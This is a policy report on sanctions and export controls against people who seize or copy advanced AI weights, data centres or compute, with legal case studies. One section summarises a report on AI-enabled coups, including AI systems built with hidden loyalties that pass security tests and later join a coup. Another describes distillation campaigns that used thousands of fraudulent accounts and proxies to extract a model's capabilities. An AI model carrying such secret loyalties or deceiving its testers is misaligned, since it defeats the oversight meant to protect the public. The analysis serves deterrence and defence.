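# Sanctions and export controls against those who unlawfully seize advanced AI systems or computing power

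## What can be seized, who might seize it, and which measures exist

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a government or international body imposes on a person, firm or country for something it has done or threatens to do. Export controls require a seller to get a government licence before supplying certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Governments have used both against weapons programmes, armed groups, hackers and officers who took power by force, and since 2022 the United States has relied on export controls to slow China's access to the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. A newer and largely untried use would be against someone who takes over an advanced AI system without any right to it.

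Unlawful seizure here means taking control of an AI system, its weights or its computing power without legal right, by force, theft, fraud or abuse of office. The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, which the developer adjusts during training. Computing power, or compute, means the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time.

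A seized AI asset may keep working for its new holder despite sanctions. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models from theft, describes weights as the product of months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing, in a compact form that a machine can execute. A thief who takes the file gets the result of that investment, and freezing the thief's bank account does not stop the model from running. Penalties and refusals of service can therefore work only to the extent that the new holder still depends on others, which varies with the asset.

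### Four assets and what each still needs

A copy of a model's weights is the hardest asset for sanctions and export controls to reach. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run such a model on their own hardware, where the developer can see little of what they do, and can remove its safety constraints. A thief with a copy of a closed model would be in much the same position. By contrast, users reach a hosted model only through the developer's systems. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, could ban accounts that misused Claude because Claude runs under its supervision.

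The holder of a stolen copy still needs chips, electricity and a few engineers who know how to set up a large model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and *CloakLM* notes that operators often run models on rented chips in shared data centres. A thief without hardware might do the same, in which case only the company renting out the chips could refuse service. The copy keeps working without software updates, though it stops improving and newer models overtake it. Money and customers matter only to a thief who wants to sell.

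A data centre depends on far more, most of it physical. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes sites that draw gigawatts of electricity through high-capacity grid connections, and notes that losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. A seizer could not run such a site without the continued work of the power company and the cooling engineers. Chips, power supplies and network equipment also fail in normal use, and a few companies make the replacements and issue the software that keeps the machines running together. Cutting off those supplies would probably degrade a cluster over months or years, since the chips already installed would keep working.

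Two things reduce that dependence. A seizer who has the building but no frontier weights can download an open-weight model, and the best of these are not far behind. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot ranks its Kimi K3 behind the top closed models overall but at the frontier in some categories. A seizer can also strip the site and use the chips to raise money. Brookings points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 chip is harder to steal. But size is not a reliable obstacle. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* traced a full rack of 72 of Nvidia's later Blackwell processors to a Shanghai data centre, where the company that had obtained it pledged it as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief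 executive once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle.

The credentials of a running service are the passwords, keys and administrator accounts used to operate it. Someone who steals them depends continuously on the provider, which supplies the chips, power and model and can cancel the credentials. Cancelling them quickly therefore matters more than any sanction, unless the thief uses the access to copy the model's weights or is an insider senior enough to decide whose credentials the provider cancels.

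The last asset is the company itself, which needs the most to keep running. A developer has to meet payroll, keep its banks, pay for cloud capacity and new chips, and retain customers and researchers who are free to leave. Financial sanctions make nearly all of this harder, but they also hurt the lawful owners, employees and customers, who are the victims of the seizure. Seizing a company, unlike stealing a file, provides the staff and equipment to build the next model, but this capacity is the part most likely to be lost if skilled people leave.

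### Four kinds of seizer

The measures available also depend on who holds the asset, largely because of what the seizer's own government will do about the seizure. The seizer may be an official or executive in the developer's home state, the government of a foreign country that hosts a data centre, an armed group there, an insider or thief, or a criminal network.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, focuses mainly on officials or executives in the developer's home state. It argues that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack would allow one person or a very small group to take over a state, even an established democracy. Rulers and generals could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI workers loyal only to them, and would no longer need to win people over. Leaders of an AI project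 could build hidden loyalties into systems that others later adopt, such as military robots that pass security tests and then join a coup. A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest capabilities for themselves and use them to gather power. Forethought recommends that developers write rules against assisting coups into their models' specifications, audit models for secret loyalties, maintain security that their own senior executives cannot bypass, and share capabilities with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments buy critical AI from more than one provider. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while gaining power, and its argument assumes AI much more capable than any that existed when it was published.

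Sanctions on a ruler work partly by imposing financial losses on the officers, officials and financiers around the ruler, some of whom may then defect. If Forethought is right about AI workers, a ruler could replace those people with AI, leaving fewer supporters to press, though the ruler would still need chips and power stations. American law presents a more basic obstacle, because the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, applies to threats whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. An American official who seized an American laboratory would be a matter for the criminal courts, and might have some control over the agencies that run sanctions. Pressure would have to come from other countries, perhaps through sanctions for an unconstitutional change of government, a ground that several programmes already use against coups.

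Whoever controls the territory where an overseas data centre stands can seize it. If that is the host government, it can make the seizure formally lawful under its own law. Brookings notes that host states may have legal powers to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors of a related risk, that a state will rewrite its tax, energy or national-security rules once the money is spent and the data centre cannot move. Whether a seizure is unlawful may therefore depend on whose law applies. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a partial solution proposed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, called "digital embassies", in which a foreign government or firm keeps its data and systems under its own national law although the machines are in the Gulf. This arrangement would make a breach easier to identify, but it would not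 prevent an armed seizure.

Unlike a host government, an armed group that controls the territory around a data centre has no legislature to legalise the seizure afterwards, and it probably has few people who can run a liquid-cooled cluster. A broad embargo, meaning a ban on most trade or finance with a whole country or on supplying a technology to all foreigners, would also suit this case less well. When a government has taken the data centre, an embargo at least falls on the country whose rulers are responsible, but when a militia has taken it, the embargo would also punish the lawful authorities the militia defied. Where two authorities both claim to govern, it also matters which one other states recognise, meaning which they formally accept as the lawful government.

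An insider or thief may be an employee, a contractor, an outside hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Sanctions require a named target, and a careful thief may remain unidentified for a long time. The thief's backing matters as much as the thief's identity, because an engineer who flees with a file needs somewhere to run it, while an intelligence service can give it to a state that can run it in its own data centres without outside help.

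A criminal network steals to sell or extort, so it needs buyers, brokers and ways to move money. This makes it more exposed to financial measures than others who might seize AI systems or computing power. It can also be resilient. The Straits Times reports that US officials believe the existing trade in diverted Nvidia hardware is worth billions of dollars. The equipment often passes through several intermediaries before it reaches a data centre, and each can look like an ordinary customer to the one before.

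### How the measures work

Targeted sanctions fall on named people, firms, ships or sectors. The strongest common form is the blocking sanction, which freezes a named party's property and bans dealings with that party. In the United States, the president declares a national emergency under the 1977 statute and issues an order setting out the grounds for sanctions. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) then names the people and firms who meet them. From then on, Americans and American companies must freeze any of the named party's property that they hold, and may not pay, supply or serve that party without a licence from OFAC. The definition of property is broad. OFAC's *Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons*, since replaced, included intangible property and future or contingent interests, which would seem wide enough to cover a file of weights or a claim under a cloud contract.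 But a freeze works only if the property is in the United States or held by someone subject to US law, so it would not reach a file on the thief's own server abroad.

The freeze extends automatically to firms that blocked parties own, because naming every subsidiary would be slow. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), Americans must treat a company as blocked if blocked parties together own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly. This test can miss seizures because it covers ownership but not control. A militia that occupies a data centre owns none of it, and neither does an executive who has shut out the board.

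That gap may be narrowing. The law firm Davis Polk argues that guidance OFAC issued on 31 March 2026 has blurred the line between ownership and control. The guidance concerns sham transactions, in which a blocked party appears to give up property but keeps an interest in it. OFAC now tells firms to weigh all the circumstances, including the blocked party's continued involvement. Davis Polk thinks the text could be read to cover a party that directs an entity in which it never held half the shares, and complains that OFAC does not explain how this fits with the older rule. A bank would be taking a risk either way. If the United States wanted to cut off a captured company, naming the company itself would be more reliable, but it would harm the lawful owners.

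Secondary sanctions reach people whom the ordinary rules don't cover. A third-country bank that has no American owners and uses no dollars may be free to deal with a blocked party. The United States can threaten that bank with losing its accounts at American banks, or with being blocked itself, and most banks would rather give up the customer. Fear of breaching sanctions also leads banks and firms to refuse lawful dealings, which is known as overcompliance. After a seizure, overcompliance could harm the engineers trying to keep a hospital's AI service running as well as the person who took the company.

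Under export controls, an exporter first checks whether its product is on a control list, then where it is going, who will use it and for what, and applies for a licence if any of these factors requires one. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences. Its Entity List names parties that may receive controlled items only under licence because officials suspect them of illegal activity or of endangering national security, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS can also act faster, and without a public rule, by sending a company an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company alone. Such a letter to a chipmaker could stop shipments to a seized site on the day it arrives.

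Listing restricts what the target can buy but does not freeze its assets, and a legally separate subsidiary has traditionally been free to keep buying in its own name. BIS adopted an Affiliates Rule in September 2025 to change that. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed parties with stakes of 30 and 20 percent in the same foreign firm, which together would bring the firm under the restrictions. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to the trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. The suspension shows that a government may trade away a measure against one party for reasons unrelated to that party. Even in force, the rule would share the weakness of the Treasury's test, because it depends only on ownership,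 and it would exclude companies organised in the United States.

American export controls also cover many goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS can require a licence for an item made abroad if the maker used specified US technology or software, or a plant that relies on US equipment. Advanced AI chips generally meet that description wherever they are made, so an American rule can bind a Taiwanese manufacturer selling to a buyer in a third country. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that the Affiliates Rule would have applied such a rule to a firm if one of its listed owners was subject to it. The foreign direct product rules are probably the most important control on a seizer who needs replacement processors, because few makers of comparable chips fall outside them.

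An access restriction is a provider's refusal to let someone use a hosted model or cloud service. Providers can refuse under their own terms of service or because a government orders it, as the US government did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. Ordinary sanctions law already requires some refusals. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) explains that a ban on serving a sanctioned party also covers AI models and rented computing, and that under the Russia sanctions a sale to a reseller elsewhere can still be a breach if the benefit ends up in Russia. Export law is less settled when a customer uses a chip remotely and nothing crosses a border. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a bill that has passed the House would give the Commerce Department power to license such access.

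Few authorities outside Washington have all of these instruments.

| Measure | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on a named party | President sets the grounds, OFAC names parties | Council of the EU, by unanimity; member states enforce | Ministers, under a 2018 sanctions act | Security Council; member states must carry it out |
| Extension to connected firms | Ownership of 50 percent or more | Ownership or control | Ownership or control | Resolutions often cover ownership or control |
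| Penalties on third-country firms | Secondary sanctions | Can list firms that help others evade its sanctions | Can list firms that help others evade its sanctions | No general system |
| Export licences | BIS, for most commercial and dual-use items | National authorities under common rules | Department for Business and Trade | None, but can order embargoes |
| List of restricted buyers | Entity List | Lists within particular sanctions programmes | No general equivalent | Lists within particular sanctions programmes |
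| Control of foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rules | No equivalent | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Ordered refusal of service | Treasury bans; Commerce licence requirements | Bans on services in sanctions law | Bans on services in sanctions law | Possible by resolution |

The European and British tests of control suit a seizure better than the American test of ownership, but those governments lack the United States' leverage over chips. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a measure, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. It is hard to imagine a UN measure against a seizure that took place in either country or had either government's support.

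### Coercing, constraining and signalling

Scholars of sanctions commonly distinguish three aims. A government may want to coerce the target by imposing a penalty and offering to lift it if the target changes its conduct. It may want to constrain the target by making the conduct harder, whatever the target decides. Or it may want to signal to the target and others that the conduct breaks a rule the government intends to uphold.

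Coercion makes sense when the seizer can give the asset back. A host government can return a data centre, and the owner's engineers can inspect it. But if a thief agrees to delete stolen model weights, nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, so a government that lifts sanctions in exchange for that promise gets very little. When weights are stolen, the realistic aims are to limit the computing power on which the thief can run them and to deter future thieves and buyers.

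The choice between targeted measures and a broad embargo depends on whether the aim is to constrain, coerce or signal. An embargo on chips for a whole country may constrain a seizer better than a list of names, because a seizer can set up a new front company faster than officials can list it, but it also cuts off every lawful user in that country. An embargo puts more coercive pressure on a government that answers to its businesses, but that pressure is mostly wasted on a criminal network that does not care about them. A signal needs very little economic effect, and a named listing usually sends a clearer one than an embargo because it identifies the person and the act.

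### Legal grounds and the public record

OFAC has no separate sanctions regime for AI, as Legal 500 reported on 30 November 2026, but more general sanctions would cover some seizures. A 2015 US order allows the Treasury to block the assets of foreign hackers who steal trade secrets on a significant scale, and the EU and the UK have had their own programmes against cyber attacks since 2019 and 2020 respectively. These measures might well cover a thief who broke into a laboratory's network and took its model weights, but they would not cover a militia that physically seized a data centre.

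The closest American text to a specific ground for sanctions and export controls is a bill, the U.S. Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Hagerty introduced with one Republican and two Democratic colleagues. It defines "model extraction attacks" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using fraudulent credentials or breaching the owner's terms. Typically, the attacker asks the model a great many questions and trains a second model on the answers. Within 210 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to add the entities it had identified to the Entity List, along with any subsidiaries in which they own at least half. The president would have to block their property, subject to a national-interest waiver.

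The U.S. Senate bill is poorly suited to seizure. Its opening findings mention weights among the things an attacker might acquire, but its definition depends on the aim of making another model, so someone who simply runs a stolen copy may fall outside it, and someone who occupies a data centre almost certainly does. The bill covers only foreign persons and only closed models that Americans own, so it would not apply to a domestic official or executive who usurped control. A House counterpart, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. The three measures that congressional leaders had by then cleared for the annual defence bill deal with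 chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The lack of a sanctions ground covering such seizures matters less in the United States than elsewhere, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 contains no fixed list of offences. A president who found an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat could issue a new order within days. The EU would need the agreement of all 27 members to create a new sanctions programme.

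No seizure of a frontier developer's weights or of a frontier cluster appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest physical events were an attack and a diversion. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, as Brookings recounts, but nobody took them over. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai was in China in breach of export controls, but nothing indicates that anyone took it from its owner by force or theft. The record on weights is thinner and less certain. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in French translation, writes that few cases of stolen weights are known, while there are many reports of Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models. Alper also reports that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote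 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to gain illegal access to their weights.

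## Sanctions for stolen digital assets: Operation Zero, Zhisuan and model copying

The United States does not appear to have sanctioned anyone for stealing a frontier model's weights. In 2026, however, it sanctioned foreign companies over two comparable thefts, in each of which an insider copied files from an American employer and a foreign business stood to benefit. One insider copied hacking tools, and the other copied files describing how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers. Both times the government used a trade-secrets law that does not mention AI but whose wording would probably cover the sale of stolen weights.

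### Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, led Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that deals in spyware and exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into or take control of a device. Trenchant's exploits were only for the US government and selected allies. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes how Williams stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. His contracts with the broker provided for a payment on sale and periodic payments for technical support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million, and was sentenced on 24 February 2026 to 87 months in prison.

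On the day of the sentence, the Treasury and the State Department sanctioned the broker, a St Petersburg company called Matrix that trades as Operation Zero, and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The Record reports that Zelenyuk marketed hacking tools to foreign intelligence agencies and to customers in non-NATO countries. The Treasury said the company had resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026).

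The Treasury blocked seven people and firms, and the legal notice from OFAC (2026) gives the grounds for each. OFAC blocked Zelenyuk and Matrix for taking part in misappropriating intellectual property for gain. It blocked a Russian woman and a Dubai company, Special Technology Services, because Zelenyuk owned or controlled them or they acted for him. It blocked two other men for giving Zelenyuk material support, and then Advance Security Solutions because of its link to one of them, Azizjon Mamashoyev of Tashkent, whose company it was. Advance Security Solutions was three steps away from Williams, and OFAC did not have to show that the company had ever handled a stolen tool. Because each listing can supply the grounds for another, officials can follow a network outwards, but each step takes them further from the original theft.

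All of this happened after the tools had been taken, and the history of Coruna, a sophisticated iPhone-hacking toolkit, suggests how far such tools can spread. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* recounts that an unnamed government used Coruna first, then Russian spies used it against Ukrainians, and finally Chinese criminals used it to steal money and cryptocurrency. Two former L3Harris employees told the news site TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Daring Fireball's *Google’s Threat Intelligence Group on Coruna, a Powerful iOS Exploit Kit* (2026) quotes Google's researchers, who called the route "unclear" but saw signs of an active second-hand market. Coruna reached all three users within about a year, but this does not establish that Williams or Operation Zero passed it on.

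A software maker can stop an exploit from working on updated devices by repairing the flaw it depends on. A developer has no comparable way to disable a stolen copy of its model, so stolen weights would be worse in this respect. But sanctions can still interrupt payments for support like those in Williams's contracts. A buyer who needs the thief's help to run or adapt the model has to keep paying, and a freeze makes those payments harder and riskier.

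### The two laws and their tests

The Treasury acted under Executive Order 13694, the 2015 order against foreign hackers. The State Department also listed Zelenyuk, Matrix and Special Technology Services under U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023). The law firm Baker McKenzie identifies this as the first use of the act. The table compares the act with the parts of the order that OFAC applied.

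| | Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | Executive Order 13694 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Significant theft of an American's trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, by any method | Cyber-enabled activity, wholly or substantially from abroad, that misappropriates intellectual property, confidential business information or money for gain |
| Harm | A significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability | A threat to the same interests |
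| State of mind | Thieves and beneficiaries must have known, or should have known | No requirement in the wording OFAC applied |
| Supporters | Those who gave significant support for the theft | Those who gave material support to someone already blocked |
| Connected parties | Firms a target owns or controls, its agents, and a listed firm's chief executive and directors | Anyone a target owns or controls, and its agents |
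| Penalty | For firms, at least five from a menu of twelve; for individuals, a freeze and a visa ban | A freeze |
| Duration | Expires on 5 January 2030 | Continues while the president renews the emergency |

The United States can freeze a firm's property and add the firm to the Entity List. It can also bar American banks from lending the firm more than $10 million a year, ban the firm's foreign exchange transactions and bank transfers within US jurisdiction, and bar Americans from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt. The other sanctions are denial of export credit, US votes against loans to the firm from international lenders, exclusion from US government contracts, limits on the firm's role in government finance if it is a bank, visa bans for its officers, and penalties on its top executives.

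OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026) records that officials froze Operation Zero's assets, limited loans to it, and banned foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment involving the company. The freeze alone forbids almost everything the other four measures do. Officials did not use the Entity List, the penalty that restricts a company's supply of chips. That omission was reasonable for a company that trades in code, but it would be a poor choice for one running a stolen model.

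The Act fits an insider who walks out with model weights on a drive better than the order does. The order requires cyber-enabled activity that comes mainly from abroad, so an employee copying files at a desk in California may not qualify. The National Law Review notes that the Act applies however the secrets were obtained, including through a new employee who brings a former employer's files. Closed weights should also meet the federal definition of a trade secret, which broadly covers information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

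The Act does not cover every thief, though, because it applies only to foreign persons, which excludes American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. Prosecutors have to deal with insiders, as they did with Williams, while sanctions apply to the buyers abroad.

A mandatory law can also go unused. The Act requires the president to send Congress a list of offenders every year and to penalise everyone on it, unless he waives the penalties in the national interest and explains why within 15 days. But he has to penalise a company only after deciding, at his discretion, that it belongs on the list. The first list was due in mid-2023, and the first sanctions came in February 2026. Cleary Trade Watch's *PAIP Act Authorizes Sanctions for Trade Secret Theft by Chinese Actors* (2023) predicted from the sponsors' statements that the targets would be mainly Chinese. The first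 targets were Russian, but the prediction looked more accurate in October.

### Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department release in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 until the spring of 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of the chips work as one supercomputer. By May 2023 he had founded an AI company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it while still working at Google. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that he downloaded the files to his computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

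In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge later acquitted him of espionage because there was too little evidence that he knew China's government would benefit, according to 韓 in *美國制裁中國風投公司奇績創壇 涉前Google工程師竊密案*. The theft convictions stand, and in September he received a 12-month sentence. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, the Associated Press reports.

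On 19 October 2026 the State Department used the Act for the second time. It sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing venture capital firm that runs a startup programme), two MiraclePlus funds, and a partnership owned by one of the funds. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that, according to the department, Ding applied to the programme on the basis of his experience with Google's systems, promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's technology for use in China, and received seed money in exchange for an ownership stake.

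The Treasury put the five on a different list from Operation Zero's, one for parties subject to selected penalties, but the consequences can be just as severe. Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) reproduces the entry for the older MiraclePlus fund, whose penalties include a freeze on all its property in US jurisdiction and a ban on nearly all transactions with it. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records that the Treasury issued general licences the same day. These soften the sanctions slightly by permitting classes of dealings that would otherwise be forbidden.

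MiraclePlus denies ever investing in Zhisuan. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, the firm says it had no warning from the United States and hopes to have the sanctions lifted through "candid communication". Its founder, Lu Qi, was a senior executive at Microsoft and then Baidu, and MiraclePlus grew out of the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, the American start-up investor. Its portfolio includes SiliconFlow, which runs AI models for other companies, and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering listings in Hong Kong. China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions, said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, and promised "necessary measures" unless Washington reversed the sanctions.

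### How much proof, and how far down the chain

The espionage acquittals weaken the case for sanctions less than they might seem to. To convict Ding of economic espionage, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. The Act does not require this. It requires a theft, a beneficiary who at least should have known of it, and a significant threat to American interests, and the president decides whether the facts meet that test. The jury's findings on theft therefore support the case against Zhisuan more strongly than is usual for a sanctions decision, since the thief was its founder and chief executive.

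That case is less secure on timing, because Ding began copying files in May 2022 and the Act covers only thefts from 5 January 2023 onwards. The State Department said that the relevant theft occurred after that date, presumably referring to the last months of uploads or to the download in December 2023. Ding's lawyers had also argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets. The jury disagreed, but a defendant with less valuable files might succeed with the same argument.

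In MiraclePlus's case, no court has ruled on whether it invested, though bank records and share registers could settle the question. The Act does not require officials to publish that evidence, warn a company or hear its side first, and it lets them put supporting material in a classified annex. A company can petition for removal or sue, as Alibaba and the drug-services firm WuXi AppTec did in June 2026 after the Pentagon named them as Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). But American courts generally ask whether the government's file reasonably supports its decision, and the company's assets remain frozen in the meantime.

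Even if MiraclePlus did invest, the Act is unclear about what makes a funder liable. The clause on thieves and beneficiaries includes the word "knowingly", but the clause on supporters does not. Read literally, the Act could allow a freeze on an investor that had no reason to suspect a theft. But the support must be for the theft itself, a narrower test than the order's, which covers support for anyone already blocked. If Zhisuan received money only after Ding had copied the files, an investor could argue that it had funded a company and not a theft. The government would answer that the stake let the investor share in the proceeds.

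Sanctioning funders could stop a project like Ding's, because turning his design documents into a working supercomputer takes engineers, chips and years of spending. A designation also gives other investors a reason to ask a founder who has just left Google how he got what he is offering. But founders routinely advertise experience at famous companies, and an investor who sees only a pitch can't easily tell experience from theft. Freezing a fund's assets also harms its other backers, and may make banks wary of companies in which it holds even a small stake.

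The Act requires at least five penalties, but the freeze need not be one of them, so officials could have started more cautiously with the bans on export credit, large American loans, international loans, US government contracts and American investment. A seed investor in Beijing could tolerate the first four, but the ban on American investment would have been a clear warning. Officials could then have added the freeze if MiraclePlus failed to refute the evidence. This gradual approach would give a guilty firm time to move its money. That risk justifies an immediate freeze on a thief or a buyer, but the case is weaker for an investor who may have been deceived, and weaker still for that investor's other funds.

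### Copying a model by querying it

A developer can also lose much of a model's value even if no one steals its files. The "model extraction attacks" in the BLADE Act use distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's closed model against the competitor's terms.

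Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes what American developers disclosed in February 2026. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might easily reach. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek used Claude partly to score its own model's answers so that the model could learn from the scores. Many of the accounts came from commercial proxy services, which resell access while hiding who is using it. One service managed over 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with unrelated requests, and new accounts appeared within hours of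 a ban. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

On 8 September, three US security agencies took up the accusation, naming six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Just Security concedes that the benefit of any one campaign is hard to measure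 from outside.

Distillation is a standard technique, and no general law forbids it. But opening thousands of accounts under false names to get round a ban is fraud whatever the purpose, and a sanctions case would be strongest if it rested on that fraud. Distillation itself is less clearly a seizure of the model, because the copier never controls the original or holds its weights, and the developer loses only part of its lead. The developer also sends each answer to the customer deliberately, so it is unclear whether a large collection of answers can be a trade secret. Just Security calls that question novel and therefore advises against leading with the 2022 Act. Executive Order 13694 might reach the conduct as a cyber-enabled misappropriation, though nobody has tested that reading.

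Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, pending in the House, expressly covers improper copying of AI models by entities in China and Russia. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an April draft under which officials would identify the copiers, then consider adding them to the Entity List and imposing emergency economic sanctions. The Senate's BLADE Act would require both penalties. The House bill would also set up a centre through which developers and the government could share signs of an attack. This may be more useful than the penalties, because a single developer sees only a fraction of a proxy network's traffic. A separate House committee report named three intermediaries that give Chinese companies and universities access to closed American models. Such intermediaries are better targets than researchers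 who train on the models' outputs, because their business is evading access restrictions.

### A three-phase response

Just Security proposes increasing pressure in three phases, each with conditions for reversal. In the first, the Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List and presume against granting them any licence. To list a company, the department needs only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that it threatens national security or foreign policy. It listed another Chinese developer, Zhipu, on military grounds in January 2025. For these three companies, a listing would override the more lenient policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China that Washington adopted in January 2026. They would then face stricter rules than other Chinese buyers, whose treatment would not change.

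The second phase is meant to address the renting of computing power, which the Entity List alone does not stop. The president would declare a new emergency over the misappropriation of American AI capabilities and forbid American cloud companies to rent training compute to the listed developers. He could also freeze the property of the executives and engineers who ran the campaigns and the proxy operators who supplied the accounts. Adding the developers to two further lists, one of Chinese military companies and one of firms in China's defence and surveillance sectors, would restrict their access to US government contracts and American investors.

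In the third phase, the president would impose blocking sanctions on the developers themselves, but only if the copying continued. He could then also sanction foreign cloud companies, operators of data centres outside China and smugglers who kept supplying the developers. This order is meant to preserve bargaining power, because a government that starts with full blocking has little left to threaten and gives the target less reason to change.

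The most practical difficulty is that listed companies can buy through new subsidiaries. Just Security cites research by the risk-intelligence company Kharon showing that listed Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. The Affiliates Rule was meant to stop this, and Kharon estimated that such a rule could restrict thousands of firms in nearly 100 jurisdictions, most of them in China or Russia. The rule's suspension was due to end in November 2026, but the Commerce Department extended it to January. In the first phase, a developer on the Entity List could therefore still try to buy chips through a new subsidiary, although an exporter who knew the chips were for the listed parent would need a licence. The third phase closes more of the gap because the Treasury's 50 percent rule would then apply, but a subsidiary in which listed parties held 49 percent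 would still escape restriction unless officials named it.

China can also retaliate, as it has several times in 2026. After the Pentagon updated its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, China's finance ministry barred government buyers from purchasing the products of 46 American companies. The ban exempts American-owned businesses established in China, according to Geopolitechs' *Beijing's Calibrated Response to the 1260H Designations*, which suggests that Beijing wanted to respond without driving out investors. Just Security expects stronger retaliation if the United States blocks leading Chinese developers, because China can restrict rare earths and the United States has little capacity to separate the heavier ones. It advises the United States to tie each step to documented conduct and state what would reverse it.

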